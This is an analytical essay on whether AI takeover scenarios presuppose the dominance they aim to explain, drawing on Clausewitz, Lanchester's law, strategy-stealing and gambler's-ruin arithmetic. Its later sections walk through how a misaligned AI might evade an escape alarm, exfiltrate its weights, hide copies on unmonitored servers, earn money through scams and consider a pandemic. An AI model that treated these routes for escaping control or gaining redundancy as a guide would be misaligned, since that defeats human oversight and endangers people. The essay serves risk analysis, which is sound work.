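# Whether strategies with wide safety margins presuppose the dominance they are meant to secure

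## Friction, safety margins and the charge of circularity

The bootstrapping objection challenges a defense of AI takeover scenarios. In these scenarios, a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, gains control that humans cannot reverse, either alone or with other AIs. It usually does so in steps: it escapes supervision, gathers money and computers, obtains weapons, and attacks. Critics reply that real operations never go so smoothly. Defenders answer that a strong enough AI could withstand setbacks because it would have force, backups and resources to spare. According to the bootstrapping objection, only an actor already far ahead has so much to spare, so the spare resources cannot explain how a weak actor gets ahead.

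### Friction and fog

The idea that plans meet a general resistance from the world comes from Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian soldier and theorist of war. Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, traces his use of the word "friction" to a letter of September 1806, written less than three weeks before France defeated Prussia at Jena and Auerstädt. By the time Clausewitz died, friction had become a central theme of his unfinished manuscript, which his widow published.

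Clausewitz wrote in *On War* that "everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He illustrates this with a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey by evening, with post-horses on a good road. At the last station but one he finds no horses, or very bad ones. He then meets hills, poor roads and a dark night, and is glad to find any lodging at all. Each mishap is ordinary, but they accumulate. An army suffers more than a traveller because it consists of individuals, and the least important of them can cause a delay. Rain can turn a three-hour march into one of eight hours, and fog can keep a report from reaching the general. Friction in a machine occurs at a few known points, but in war it occurs everywhere and mixes with chance, so a commander cannot work out beforehand which part will fail and place spare capacity only there.

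Friction means the accidents, delays and errors that make real operations go worse than planned. The fog of war is uncertainty about the situation, the enemy and one's own forces. The phrase goes back to a passage in which Clausewitz estimated that three-fourths of the things on which action in war depends lie hidden in "clouds of great uncertainty". Fog is one cause of friction, and Clausewitz counted bad information, along with danger, bodily exertion and other difficulties, as part of a "general friction". The only remedy he knew was an army's habituation to war, which no general can supply at short notice and for which peacetime exercises are a weak substitute.

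Writers on military technology mostly doubt that machines remove friction. Watts treats it as a structural feature of combat between opposing sides that technology is unlikely to eliminate. Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, expects military AI to worsen the fog of war, and cites a RAND Corporation wargame in which machines treated human attempts to calm a crisis as threats or as openings to exploit. Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, finds that new technologies reduce some kinds of friction, amplify others and may introduce new ones. This literature is about armies that use AI, and a superintelligent planner would presumably avoid many mistakes that human staffs make. But it would still face the weather and the enemy's choices, and the bootstrapping debate starts from the premise that some friction remains.

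### Margin and dominance

Clausewitz also recommended leaving room for accidents, and thought no other human activity needs so large a margin for chance. A margin, or slack, is the resources, time or options an actor has beyond what the plan needs if all goes well. An expedition that needs three days' food and carries five has a margin of two days. Redundancy is margin in the form of duplicates, such as a second radio in case the first fails. A slack-rich strategy relies on large margins rather than precise execution to succeed. An army that surrounds a town with ten times the defenders' numbers and can maintain the siege all winter has a great deal of slack, whereas a burglar who needs the alarm to fail, the guard to doze and the car to start at once has almost none.

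Determination cannot replace slack. Clausewitz warned that a powerful will can crush the obstacles in its way, "but certainly the machine along with them". Pushing through friction uses up resources, and an actor with few to spare soon has to stop.

Dominance means having enough power to prevail over all opponents even if they combine. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead of this size a "decisive strategic advantage", which became the standard term in the AI debate. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, quotes the definition as technological and other advantages sufficient for an AI "to achieve complete world domination". Sotala adds a lesser level, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths, though an actor that reaches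 it might still lose.

Bostrom's definition doesn't specify what domination consists of. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale proposes a test that is easier to apply, under which the actor must be able, and plausibly willing, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the holder may have to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones.

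### The exchange

The first of the argument's three steps is the claim that friction ruins clever plans. Pimpale collects several criticisms of this kind. A "wonderweapon" may take electrical power, physical experiments and time as well as intelligence. It may malfunction when someone first uses it outside the laboratory, the victim may retaliate, and the secrets behind it may leak to rivals. A takeover plan that depends on a new weapon working the first time, before anyone notices, is exposed to all of these problems.

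The reply is that a much stronger actor can absorb friction, because it has other weapons if the first fails and more outposts if one falls. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues describe the strongest form of this view, which they call the dominance doctrine, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*. It holds that whoever first builds superintelligent AI gains a lead large enough to neutralise all other actors' defences with relatively few resources and little risk. The doctrine assumes that human operators keep control of the AI. People who expect humanity to lose control largely share its estimate of how powerful the technology would be, but expect the AI itself to hold the lead. Military history offers some support for the idea that an actor can win despite friction. Watts judges that the victorious side in the 1991 Gulf War met about as much of it as the Germans did in their conquest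 of France and the Low Countries in 1940.

The bootstrapping objection is that a weak actor has nothing to spare for safety margins. Sotala observes that in the standard scenario, an AI has to acquire the resources for a takeover either under the constant supervision of its creators or while on the run from them. It must obtain every hidden server and every dollar in a false account through a plan that could go wrong. It faces friction from the start but has wide margins only near the end. If a defender says that margins also explain the early successes, those margins need their own explanation. The charge of circularity is that the account then either regresses without end or at some point assumes the strength it was supposed to explain.

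### A plan of ten steps

A calculation makes both the reply and the objection more exact. Suppose a plan has ten necessary steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If every step has one independent backup, a step fails only when both the original and the backup fail, which happens one time in a hundred. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The table assumes that a backup requires as many resources as the original.

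| Backups per step | Chance that a step works | Chance that the plan works | Cost, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% | 10 |
| One | 99% | 90% | 20 |
| Two | 99.9% | 99% | 30 |

In the terms of *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, another Effective Altruism Forum entry, the bare plan is conjunctive because it requires several conditions together, so its probability cannot exceed that of its least likely condition. A backup makes a step disjunctive because any one of several attempts is enough, so the step's chance of success is at least that of the best attempt. The defender of the takeover scenario was relying on the fact that redundancy makes a plan more robust without making the actor more skilled at any step. The objector was relying on the last column. An actor with the means for only ten steps cannot add backups, so its chance of success stays at 35%.

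Two of the assumptions matter a good deal. In the table, each step has its own backup, but some resources are more flexible. If an actor holds three general-purpose spares, each allowing one new attempt at any failed step, the plan works about 97% of the time and uses at most thirteen steps' worth of resources. Money is often this flexible, but a spare laboratory cannot replace a lost informant. Some failures also allow no second attempt.

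The assumption of independence, on the other hand, makes the plan look more likely to succeed than it is. Suppose that each step has a 5% chance of an event that defeats the original attempt and all its backups together, such as discovery by the authorities, and that other causes bring the total risk that a single attempt fails to 10%. One backup per step then raises the plan's chance of success to only about 58%, and no number of backups can raise it above 60%. This is the more worrying case for a covert operation, because the discovery of one attempt tends to expose the rest.

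### Strict and practical readings

The margins in the table are multiples of the resources the plan requires and have no fixed relation to what the rest of the world owns. This distinction separates two versions of the objection.

A small firm with a year's expenses in the bank has a wide margin against a bad quarter and dominates nobody. This refutes the strict reading of the charge, on which having wide margins logically requires already being able to prevail over everyone. One could rescue the strict reading by counting a margin as wide only if it would absorb anything that all opponents together might do. That would make the claim true by definition, but it would leave open whether an actor could reach that position through smaller margins.

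On the practical reading, an actor below some threshold of resources will probably fail before it can build the safety margins that would have saved it. It has to pass through a stage when its margins are thin and one ordinary setback could end the effort. The longer that stage lasts, the more setbacks the actor will face. Because this claim is about likelihood, one weak actor's survival or failure would not settle it. Whether it holds depends on where the threshold lies, how long an actor takes to reach it, and how often an ordinary setback is fatal.

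The threshold is unlikely to be the same for every route to power. Pimpale asks what material each route needs before it can start. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, a biological weapon needs a wet laboratory, and a cyberweapon needs only a computer. The threshold also depends on the opposition. Sotala makes this point about biological warfare, where the offensive skill that would pose a major risk depends on how good the world's defences are. So the practical objection might be sound for one route and weak for another. It might also be sound today and weak in a few years, or the reverse if defences improve.

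### Margin over whom, and from where

An actor can have a margin over its next obstacle without having one over all its opponents combined. An AI that wants to copy itself off a company's servers has to get past that company's security staff, but not yet the world's armies. How large an advantage an actor needs therefore depends on which opponents it is measured against. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants considered the estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this far too demanding, since a project could aim at a small, well-chosen part of the world's resources instead of outproducing the whole world. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold increase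 would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. A margin over one opponent lasts only as long as the others don't intervene, so much depends on whether they notice and whether they combine.

Margins also come from different sources. An actor can build one from money, labour or time that it already has. The ten-step table assumes this, and the objection applies fully here. An actor can also gain a margin by copying, if a duplicate costs much less than the original, as is usual with software. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*, in Cold Takes, considers AIs that are no cleverer than people but quickly come to rival human civilisation in numbers and resources. Allies can supply a margin for reasons of their own, as local rebels did for the few hundred Spaniards who brought down the Aztec empire. Or the owners of resources can give the actor control of them. Sotala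 imagines a company that puts an AI in charge of its business and lets it use the company's resources as it wishes.

A copied safety margin takes fewer resources than the table suggests. A borrowed margin relies on someone else's resources, which they may withdraw when interests diverge. A margin received as a gift requires no victory over anyone, although the giver may later want it back. The main replies to the practical objection each rely on one of these less demanding sources, and they differ on which would be available to an AI while it was still weak.

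## The view that only the already strong can afford margins

In a contest, the value of a resource depends on what the opponent has, so the same soldier or dollar may add less safety for the smaller side. If that holds generally, a weak actor's problem is worse than a shortage of supplies, because its small size makes it lose faster and those losses keep it small. Writers on war worked out much of this argument long before anyone applied it to AI.

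### Numbers, reserves and manoeuvre

Clausewitz called superior numbers the most general principle of victory, provided the superiority is large enough to outweigh everything else that affects a battle. He searched recent European history for victories over an enemy at least twice as strong and accepted only two, both won by Frederick the Great in 1757. By Clausewitz's figures, 25,000 men beat 50,000 at Rossbach and 30,000 beat 80,000 at Leuthen. But Frederick had lost at Kolin earlier that year with 30,000 against 50,000, and Napoleon lost at Leipzig with 160,000 against 280,000. Clausewitz concluded that even the most talented general would find it very difficult to beat an enemy twice his strength.

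Reserves are the military form of safety margin. Clausewitz gave them two uses, to prolong or renew a fight and to meet the unforeseen. A commander has to take them from the fighting force, which hurts the weaker side more. A general with 100,000 men who faces 50,000 can hold back 30,000 and still outnumber the enemy at the front, but if the general with 50,000 holds back the same number, he has only 20,000 left to fight. A reserve also has to arrive in time. Clausewitz's examples of reserves that serve no purpose were Prussian troops in 1806. Prussia kept about 20,000 men in Brandenburg, too far away to reach the campaign that ended at Jena, and left another 25,000 further east to mobilise later.

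In *Strategy* (1987), the military strategist Edward Luttwak explains why a side without superior force has to fight in a riskier way. In attrition, an army treats the enemy as a collection of targets and destroys them one by one with superior firepower. The results are roughly proportional to the effort, so attrition requires material superiority, but it is also forgiving, because a shell that misses or a battalion that arrives late only slightly reduces the total. In what Luttwak calls relational manoeuvre, an army avoids the enemy's strengths and attacks a weak point whose loss will disable the whole force, such as a headquarters or a supply route. This gives the weaker side a chance, because the gains can be far out of proportion to the force used, but it depends on accurate information, surprise and precise timing. If the supposed weak point turns out to be well defended, a small force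 may lose everything at once.

Seeking surprise also weakens the main attack and adds more that can go wrong, because an army may have to take a bad road, move at night or send troops to stage a false attack elsewhere. Luttwak points out that in the extreme case, an army could use so much of its strength on deception that it caught the enemy completely unprepared and still lost.

Attrition resembles a version of the ten-step plan with many interchangeable attempts, and manoeuvre resembles the bare plan with its 35% chance of success. The weaker side has to use the method that friction harms most, and it has the least to spare when something fails. Luttwak treats the two as ends of a scale, and most real campaigns mix them. Armies have won great victories by manoeuvre, so his contrast supports the claim that the weaker side runs a greater risk, but not that it must lose.

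### Lanchester's square law

In 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester tried to quantify the value of superior strength. He imagined two forces with modern weapons, so that every unit can aim at any enemy unit. Each side then loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still shooting.

Suppose 100 units fight 50 of equal quality, and each unit has a one in twenty chance of disabling an enemy in each short round. In the first round the larger force loses 2.5 units on average and the smaller force loses 5. That leaves 97.5 against 45, so a ratio of 2 to 1 has become nearly 2.2 to 1. After three rounds about 93 units face 35, which is more than 2.6 to 1. Each hit by the larger force leaves it with fewer enemies to disable and fewer shooting at it.

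The general result takes a few lines. Let A and B be the numbers of units on the two sides. Let a be the rate at which one unit of A disables units of B, and b the rate at which one unit of B disables units of A. Then:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB makes both right-hand sides −abAB, so aA·dA/dt equals bB·dB/dt. These are half the rates at which aA² and bB² change, so the difference aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. On this account, a side's fighting strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, and the side with greater strength wins.

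With equal quality, 100² − 50² = 7,500, so the larger side still has √7,500 units, or about 87, after destroying all 50 of the smaller side's units. It has lost about 13. For a draw, the smaller side's quality has to make up for the square of its shortfall in numbers. The table compares this with Lanchester's linear law, which he proposed for fighting in which a side cannot use all its units at once, such as a series of single combats.

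| Smaller side's numbers, relative to the larger | Quality needed to draw (square law) | Quality needed to draw (linear law) |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 4 times | 2 times |
| One fifth | 25 times | 5 times |
| One tenth | 100 times | 10 times |
| One hundredth | 10,000 times | 100 times |

The outcome changes sharply near the point of a draw. Ten units that are each 90 times as good as each of the 100 units they face will all die, and about 32 of their enemies will survive. If they are 133 times as good, they win and half of them survive. This supports the objection, since an actor slightly short of the threshold ends with nothing, but it also suggests that an actor slightly past it has a comfortable margin.

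The square law assumes that every unit can reach every enemy and shifts its fire at once when a target falls. It also assumes that quality stays constant, that nobody retreats or brings up reinforcements, and that the fight continues until one side is gone. It leaves out terrain, surprise and friction. In 1962 Seymour Deitchman adapted the equations to guerrilla war, in which hidden fighters can aim at soldiers they see. The soldiers fire back into an area and hit fewer people the more thinly the guerrillas spread out, so the hidden side needs far fewer fighters than the square law would suggest.

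The empirical evidence for the square law is weak. J. H. Engel reported in 1954 that the law closely matched American losses on Iwo Jima in 1945, but he had no daily figures for the Japanese side and had to infer them from the model. Daniel Willard's 1962 study of some 1,500 land battles between 1618 and 1905 found little sign of the law. In 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes used daily data from both sides at Kursk and in the Ardennes, and found that none of the basic versions fitted well or did consistently better than the others. The hundredfold figure is therefore not a measured requirement. A smaller force in an open fight still usually needs better quality to survive, and may need much better quality, but a covert AI would try to avoid an open fight.

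### If the majority can copy every strategy

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption concerns growth as well as battle. Suppose misaligned AIs control 1% of the world's resources and humans the other 99%. Under the assumption, for any strategy the AIs could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain it about as much influence. The influence must be flexible, meaning that people can decide later how to use it. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, argued that the humans could then divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AIs. By symmetry, all hundred groups can expect equal influence, so the AIs' expected share remains 1%.

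The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In the board game Hex, an extra stone never hurts the player who owns it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere, then follow that same strategy and win. Both players can't win, so the second player has no winning strategy. The first player in this proof doesn't need to watch an opponent and copy their moves. Similarly, Christiano's majority needs to be as good as the AIs at finding strategies, but it doesn't need to observe what they do.

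A small actor's share grows only if its resources grow faster than everyone else's. If it doubled its resources every year while the rest of the world grew by 20%, it would go from 1% of the total to half in nine years. But if the others could use the same methods and also doubled every year, it would still have 1% after nine years, despite being 512 times richer. Luck doesn't remove this limit, because an actor whose expected share is 1% cannot have more than a 1% chance of ending up with everything. Christiano added that a large human coalition could often do better than copying, since a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful.

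He thought the assumption was not strictly true but close enough to reason from, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. The most important was alignment. If people can build very capable AIs but cannot make them pursue human goals, then building one is a good strategy for a misaligned AI but a bad one for humans, however many resources humans have. Other failures let a small actor get more than its share. An AI that doesn't need clean air or healthy people can threaten to release a plague. A 1% minority that cares little whether the world survives might demand half of everything in exchange for not destroying it, and the majority has no equivalent threat. An AI that starts with 1% of resources and devotes them all to gaining long-run influence would end up with about 9% of that influence if humans devoted only a tenth of theirs.

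Critics have also replied that the small actor can hide. The majority would naturally respond to a dangerous minority with overwhelming force, but it cannot use force against an opponent it hasn't noticed. If a single attack can eliminate the majority, the majority cannot copy it afterward. Defenders of the assumption respond that it requires only that an equally good strategy exist for the majority, which could include guarding against hidden attackers beforehand. That answer is logically sound, but it makes the outcome depend on whether people take those precautions.

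Hiding also has disadvantages, for the reasons Luttwak gives. A hidden AI has to use some of its few resources on concealment and pass up any growth that would attract attention. It also risks the kind of discovery that defeats every backup at once. The reply is therefore most convincing for an attack that needs few resources to prepare.

The strategy-stealing assumption is not a prediction that things will go well. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). If development continues as fast as possible, he considers takeover in that period "something like a coin flip" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and gave roughly a one in three chance that, without a slowdown,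 superintelligence would arrive within that year.

These forecasts are compatible with the assumption because they concern the case where its main condition fails. Christiano expects that people may lose control of the systems they are producing while AI is rapidly improving AI. The majority would then have no trustworthy AI to match the strategies of the misaligned systems, and its 99% of the resources would be much less useful than the symmetry argument implies.

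### The China argument

A blunter version of the objection is that a conqueror must be more powerful than the rest of the world combined. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls this reasoning the "China Argument" and rejects it. According to the argument, China is far more capable than any individual human but cannot take over the world, so an AI would have to be far more capable than the most capable human before it could. On this view, the AI would have to start with the power of a major state or grow faster than everyone else for some time.

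Kokotajlo bases the premise about outweighing the world on claims he heard from various people, including Christiano and Katja Grace, who ran the reading group on Bostrom's book. He cites no text by either of them. Christiano did compare sizes when he discussed the world's militaries in that group, but he was responding to a point about one team's productivity and did not state a general rule that the larger side always wins.

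His other statements fit the premise badly. A minority that obtains half the world through threats has not outweighed anyone. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano said in the same November lectures that an AI could recruit human allies or play people with conflicting goals off against each other. An AI stronger than everyone combined would have little need to do either. The full premise is better treated as Kokotajlo's summary of a view that was common in discussion than as a position Grace or Christiano has defended in print.

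The example of China also only partly supports the argument. China's power comes from more than a billion people of ordinary human ability, and its rivals have equally able people and nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that great resources are not enough when opponents are equally skilled and can join forces, but it reveals little about whether a much more skilled actor would need such resources. Kokotajlo's main counterexamples are the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the sixteenth century, who defeated far larger opponents with the help of local divisions.

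Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, sets out a more careful version of the argument, based on growth. In this version, sudden jumps in technology are rare, so one project would seem to need to innovate faster than everyone else combined to pull ahead of the whole world. If it came close, the others would form a coalition against it. Kokotajlo replies that a leading project can use everything the others publish while keeping some of its own discoveries secret.

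Suppose that the leader makes 12 discoveries a year, nine rivals make 10 each, and every project publishes half of its discoveries. Each year, 51 discoveries become public. Including its own secrets, the leader can use 57 and each rival can use 56. The leader's lead over each rival grows every year, even though it makes less than an eighth of the discoveries. If the nine rivals shared all their secrets with one another, each could use 96. Kokotajlo expects such sharing to be difficult, because progress in AI depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face.

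A small lead could matter a great deal if technology moved quickly. Kokotajlo judges that at several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it was thirty years earlier. If AI brings change 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution did, the equivalent lead would be about four months to three years. On this basis, Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project would become able to take over at 30% or more. The historical comparison is rough, and Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology secret.

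Even if Kokotajlo is right, the reply applies mostly to an actor that is already ahead. A runaway AI on a few rented servers can read what others publish, but so can everyone else, and the AI has few secrets of its own. The 2019 model is a good answer to the claim that a winner must out-innovate the world, but it does little to solve the weak actor's problem.

### Thin margins and repeated bets

None of these arguments establishes the strict reading, that wide margins logically require dominance. Lanchester's law compares an actor with the opponent it is fighting, which may be a small part of the world. The strategy-stealing assumption concerns shares, but an actor with a small share can have a wide margin. One per cent of the world's economic output is more than a trillion dollars a year, enough to absorb many accidents. The China argument comes closest, but its conclusion is that victory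 requires dominance. Even if that were true, an actor could build wide margins before becoming dominant.

The practical reading is more plausible. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) applies it to present-day armed forces. To defeat them, an AI would have to take control of existing weapons, build its own, or persuade militaries not to fight. Steckler once commanded a company with about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and writes that AI agents could disable virtually none of this equipment, even if they controlled the entire internet and power grid. Steckler does not think any single obstacle is insurmountable, but is sceptical of a takeover because the AI would have to overcome all of them.

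This kind of estimate depends on who controls the weapons. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects every military eventually to depend on AI for protection from other countries' AI-run militaries. If the systems running the American and Chinese forces were both misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, using the same forces that now make a takeover harder.

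The gambler's ruin, a standard problem in probability, makes the practical objection more precise. A player starts with a few of the 100 chips in a game, bets one chip each round, and stops at 100 or zero. The table shows the player's chance of winning all 100 chips when the rounds are fair and when the player is skilled enough to win 55% of rounds.

| Chips at the start | Chance of winning all 100, fair rounds | Chance of winning all 100, with a 55% chance per round |
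|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 18% |
| 5 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 10% | 87% |
| 20 | 20% | 98% |

The column of fair rounds corresponds to the strategy-stealing assumption, since a player with no advantage over the others has a chance of winning everything equal to their starting share. The last column shows how much an advantage in skill helps at different margins. With one chip, the skilled player usually fails, mostly early on and through ordinary bad luck. With ten chips, the same player usually wins, although the opponents still hold 90. The player needed a margin but not dominance, so the table contradicts the strict reading and supports the practical one.

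The result depends on the size of the stakes. A skilled player who starts with one chip but can bet half a chip at a time wins 33% of the time instead of 18%, though the game takes longer. An AI that can test its plans on small targets is in a similar position, as long as a small failure doesn't reveal it. The result also depends on the rule that players can gain chips only by risking the ones they have. An actor that could gain them without betting, for instance by copying itself or earning money in ordinary work, could get from one chip to ten without having to survive the rounds in between.

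## The view that an AI could grow its own margins

One common reply to the bootstrapping objection relies on the fact that copying a trained AI costs almost nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend a version of this reply. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book's online supplement includes a page, *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, where they answer a similar objection.

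A person takes decades to become a skilled worker, but a developer with one skilled AI can run as many copies as the available computers allow. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at once in August 2025. They therefore expect little delay between an AI becoming able to take over with a million instances and that many instances existing. The AI would first use human computers, factories and laboratories, and then use those to build its own. They add that it would start with an industrial economy around it, which humans did not have when they began building a civilisation from nothing on the savannah.

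Early humans show that an actor can start from almost nothing, but they took hundreds of thousands of years, many groups died out, and no stronger species was trying to stop them. Copying is the more important part of the reply, because it lets a weak AI gain redundancy with few resources.

Suppose an AI runs in one place and has a 20% chance of losing that place each month. Its chance of lasting a year is 0.8¹², or about 7%. If it runs in five places with independent risks and replaces any lost copy at the end of each month, it is lost only if all five fail in the same month, and its chance of lasting the year rises to 99.6%. Shared risks matter here as they did in the ten-step plan. A 2% monthly chance that investigators find and delete every copy lowers the figure to 78%, still far above 7%.

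Storing a copy of an AI is much easier than running one. The AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book takes up eight terabytes, which fits on a hard drive costing a few hundred dollars. A stored copy can stay hidden for years, but it does nothing until someone runs it on suitable chips.

### Sable, stage by stage

The book's central chapters tell the story of an AI named Sable. SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the plot, and AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes passages that the makers of a video version changed.

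The company Galvanic tests the AI model Sable by running it for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, to solve mathematical problems. Sable uses part of the time to think about its own situation. It has no money and no copies elsewhere, but it has plenty of time. According to the passages AI in Context quotes, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think as much. Galvanic has an alarm for signs that a model wants to escape, but Sable's reasoning changes form during the night and the alarm does not go off.

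The next day Galvanic trains Sable further on the reasoning that solved the problems, and unknowingly strengthens habits that Sable planted in that reasoning. Days later Galvanic releases the model to corporate customers. Sable's instances begin to coordinate, and they take a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They then set up a base on 2,000 unmonitored GPUs.

| Stage | Where Sable runs | What one setback would cost |
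|---|---|---|
| Overnight test | Galvanic's computers | Everything, if the engineers notice |
| Further training | Galvanic's computers | The plan, though a quiet failure might allow another attempt |
| Release to companies | Galvanic's and its customers' computers | Everything, if Galvanic discovers the coordination and withdraws the model |
| Independent base | Customers' computers and 2,000 hidden GPUs | The base, which Sable could rebuild from a stored copy |
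| Release of a smaller model to the public | Almost everywhere | Much of its reach, and possibly its secrecy |
| Gathering money and helpers | Almost everywhere | Usually one account or one helper |
| Pandemic | Almost everywhere | Open conflict with people whose work it still needs |
| Robot workforce | Increasingly its own machines | Some machines |

Sable's margins are thin during the first three rows, which probably cover a few weeks at most. The story attributes its survival in this stage to failures in Galvanic's monitoring rather than to spare resources. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares call the carelessness of Galvanic and of humanity one of the story's weakest points. A company that took the first warnings seriously would have shut Sable down.

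They defend the choice by saying that they expect real AI companies to blunder more than Galvanic does, and that if Galvanic had been careful, a smarter AI would have escaped later unless humanity stopped building them. If each new AI had a 10% chance of getting through the early stages, at least one of ten would do so about 65% of the time. That is a good reason for people to worry, but it doesn't give any one of the ten a wider margin, because an AI gains nothing from the later success of another with different goals. The 65% also assumes that nobody learns from the failures. A few public failures might lead companies to tighten security or governments to halt development.

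Once Sable has its base, ordinary setbacks do it little harm. It tries to make itself more intelligent but finds that further training would alter its goals, so for most of the story it extends its reach instead. It secretly replaces the weights of a smaller model, Sable-mini, which Galvanic then releases to the public. For two months the instances befriend lonely people, run scams and earn wages as remote freelancers. If an employer becomes suspicious, Sable loses only that job.

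After another three months, Sable's main worry is competition. It can sabotage most rival AI projects but not some isolated military laboratories, and it considers ways to weaken humanity before a rival appears. The pandemic follows while Sable still depends on human workers to keep the power on. Wide margins against everyday accidents therefore don't spare it from having to take a large risk. People respond by devoting every GPU in the world to Sable-mini, which they need to design treatments, and robots replace the workers who die. Three years after its creation, Sable understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself and becomes a superintelligence.

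Yudkowsky and Soares present the Sable story as an illustration and predict only its ending. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they explain that they chose a slow and comprehensible course of events. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have gone straight from the laboratory to superintelligence. That version would have almost no thin-margin stage, but it would depend entirely on how fast an AI can improve itself with the computers it has.

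### Several hundred million copies

In a 2022 Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky made a well-known estimate of how many copies of an AI there could be. He assumed that around 2036 a developer trains an AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year each. That many copies would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and equal to between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

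Karnofsky adapted both figures from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra. His figure for the computing power needed to run each copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using that estimate instead would cut the result to 30 million copies. But his figure for training is also low, and a higher one would raise the result again. The number of copies depends on the ratio between the two figures, so a tenfold error in either gives a tenfold error in the result. Karnofsky expected the first copies to earn money for more hardware and to find ways of running on less of it, so that the population might soon reach billions.

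One critic calculated that a training run of this size would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's annual output. Governments would probably fund and direct such a project, and rivals would follow within six months to two years. The critic also doubted that anyone could put hundreds of millions of new workers to use so quickly, because managers would have to organise them and most inventions need prototypes, trials and official approval before they earn anything. More copies of the AI would do little to reduce these obstacles. The critic still found takeover plausible, because it might require far fewer copies.

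Developers rarely publish the figures needed to repeat the calculation for present models, but a rough estimate is possible. One outside guess is that training a leading model of 2026 takes 10²⁷ calculations. A model that uses a trillion parameters needs about two calculations per parameter to produce each token, or fragment of a word, which is 10¹⁴ calculations per second at 50 tokens per second. The training computers could therefore run about 300,000 copies for a year, a thousandth of Karnofsky's number and close to Yudkowsky and Soares's guess for GPT-5. The number of copies is a poor measure of labour, because each copy writes much faster than a person but may still fail at things a person finds easy.

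A weak AI's larger difficulty is that someone else owns the computers used to train it. Karnofsky recognised that people could shut the servers down, and argued that the AIs would need at least one "headquarters", a property where they could run safely, which human allies might rent for them. He thought that even a single escaped AI could make a few copies of itself, earn money and rent more servers while looking like an ordinary trading firm. Tests of whether real agents can replicate and earn money can partly check this claim. An escaped AI would still have far fewer chips than its developer. Sable's hidden base has 1% of the GPUs that Galvanic used for the overnight test.

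### How long catching up takes

A short formula gives the time that a small actor needs to match a large one. Suppose the AI starts with resources A and the opponents with W, and the two grow at continuous rates g and w. They are equal at the time T when:

A·e^(gT) = W·e^(wT)

Dividing both sides by A·e^(wT) and writing R for the starting ratio W/A gives e^((g − w)T) = R. Taking logarithms:

T = ln(R)/(g − w)

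Suppose an actor's opponents have a million times its resources. If their resources stay constant, the actor must double its own about 20 times to catch up, which takes about 20 months at one doubling a month. If its resources double every year while its opponents' grow by 3% a year, it needs about 21 years.

A loss raises R and so adds to the time. An actor that loses 90% of its resources has to grow tenfold to recover, which takes 3.3 doublings. Fast growth is therefore a kind of margin, because a fast-growing actor recovers in months from a loss that would take a slow-growing one years to make up.

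Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been growing about tenfold a year.

| AI's growth | World's growth | Time to catch up from one millionth | Delay after losing 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every month | None | 20 months | 3.3 months |
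| Tenfold every year | 3% a year | 6 years | 1 year |
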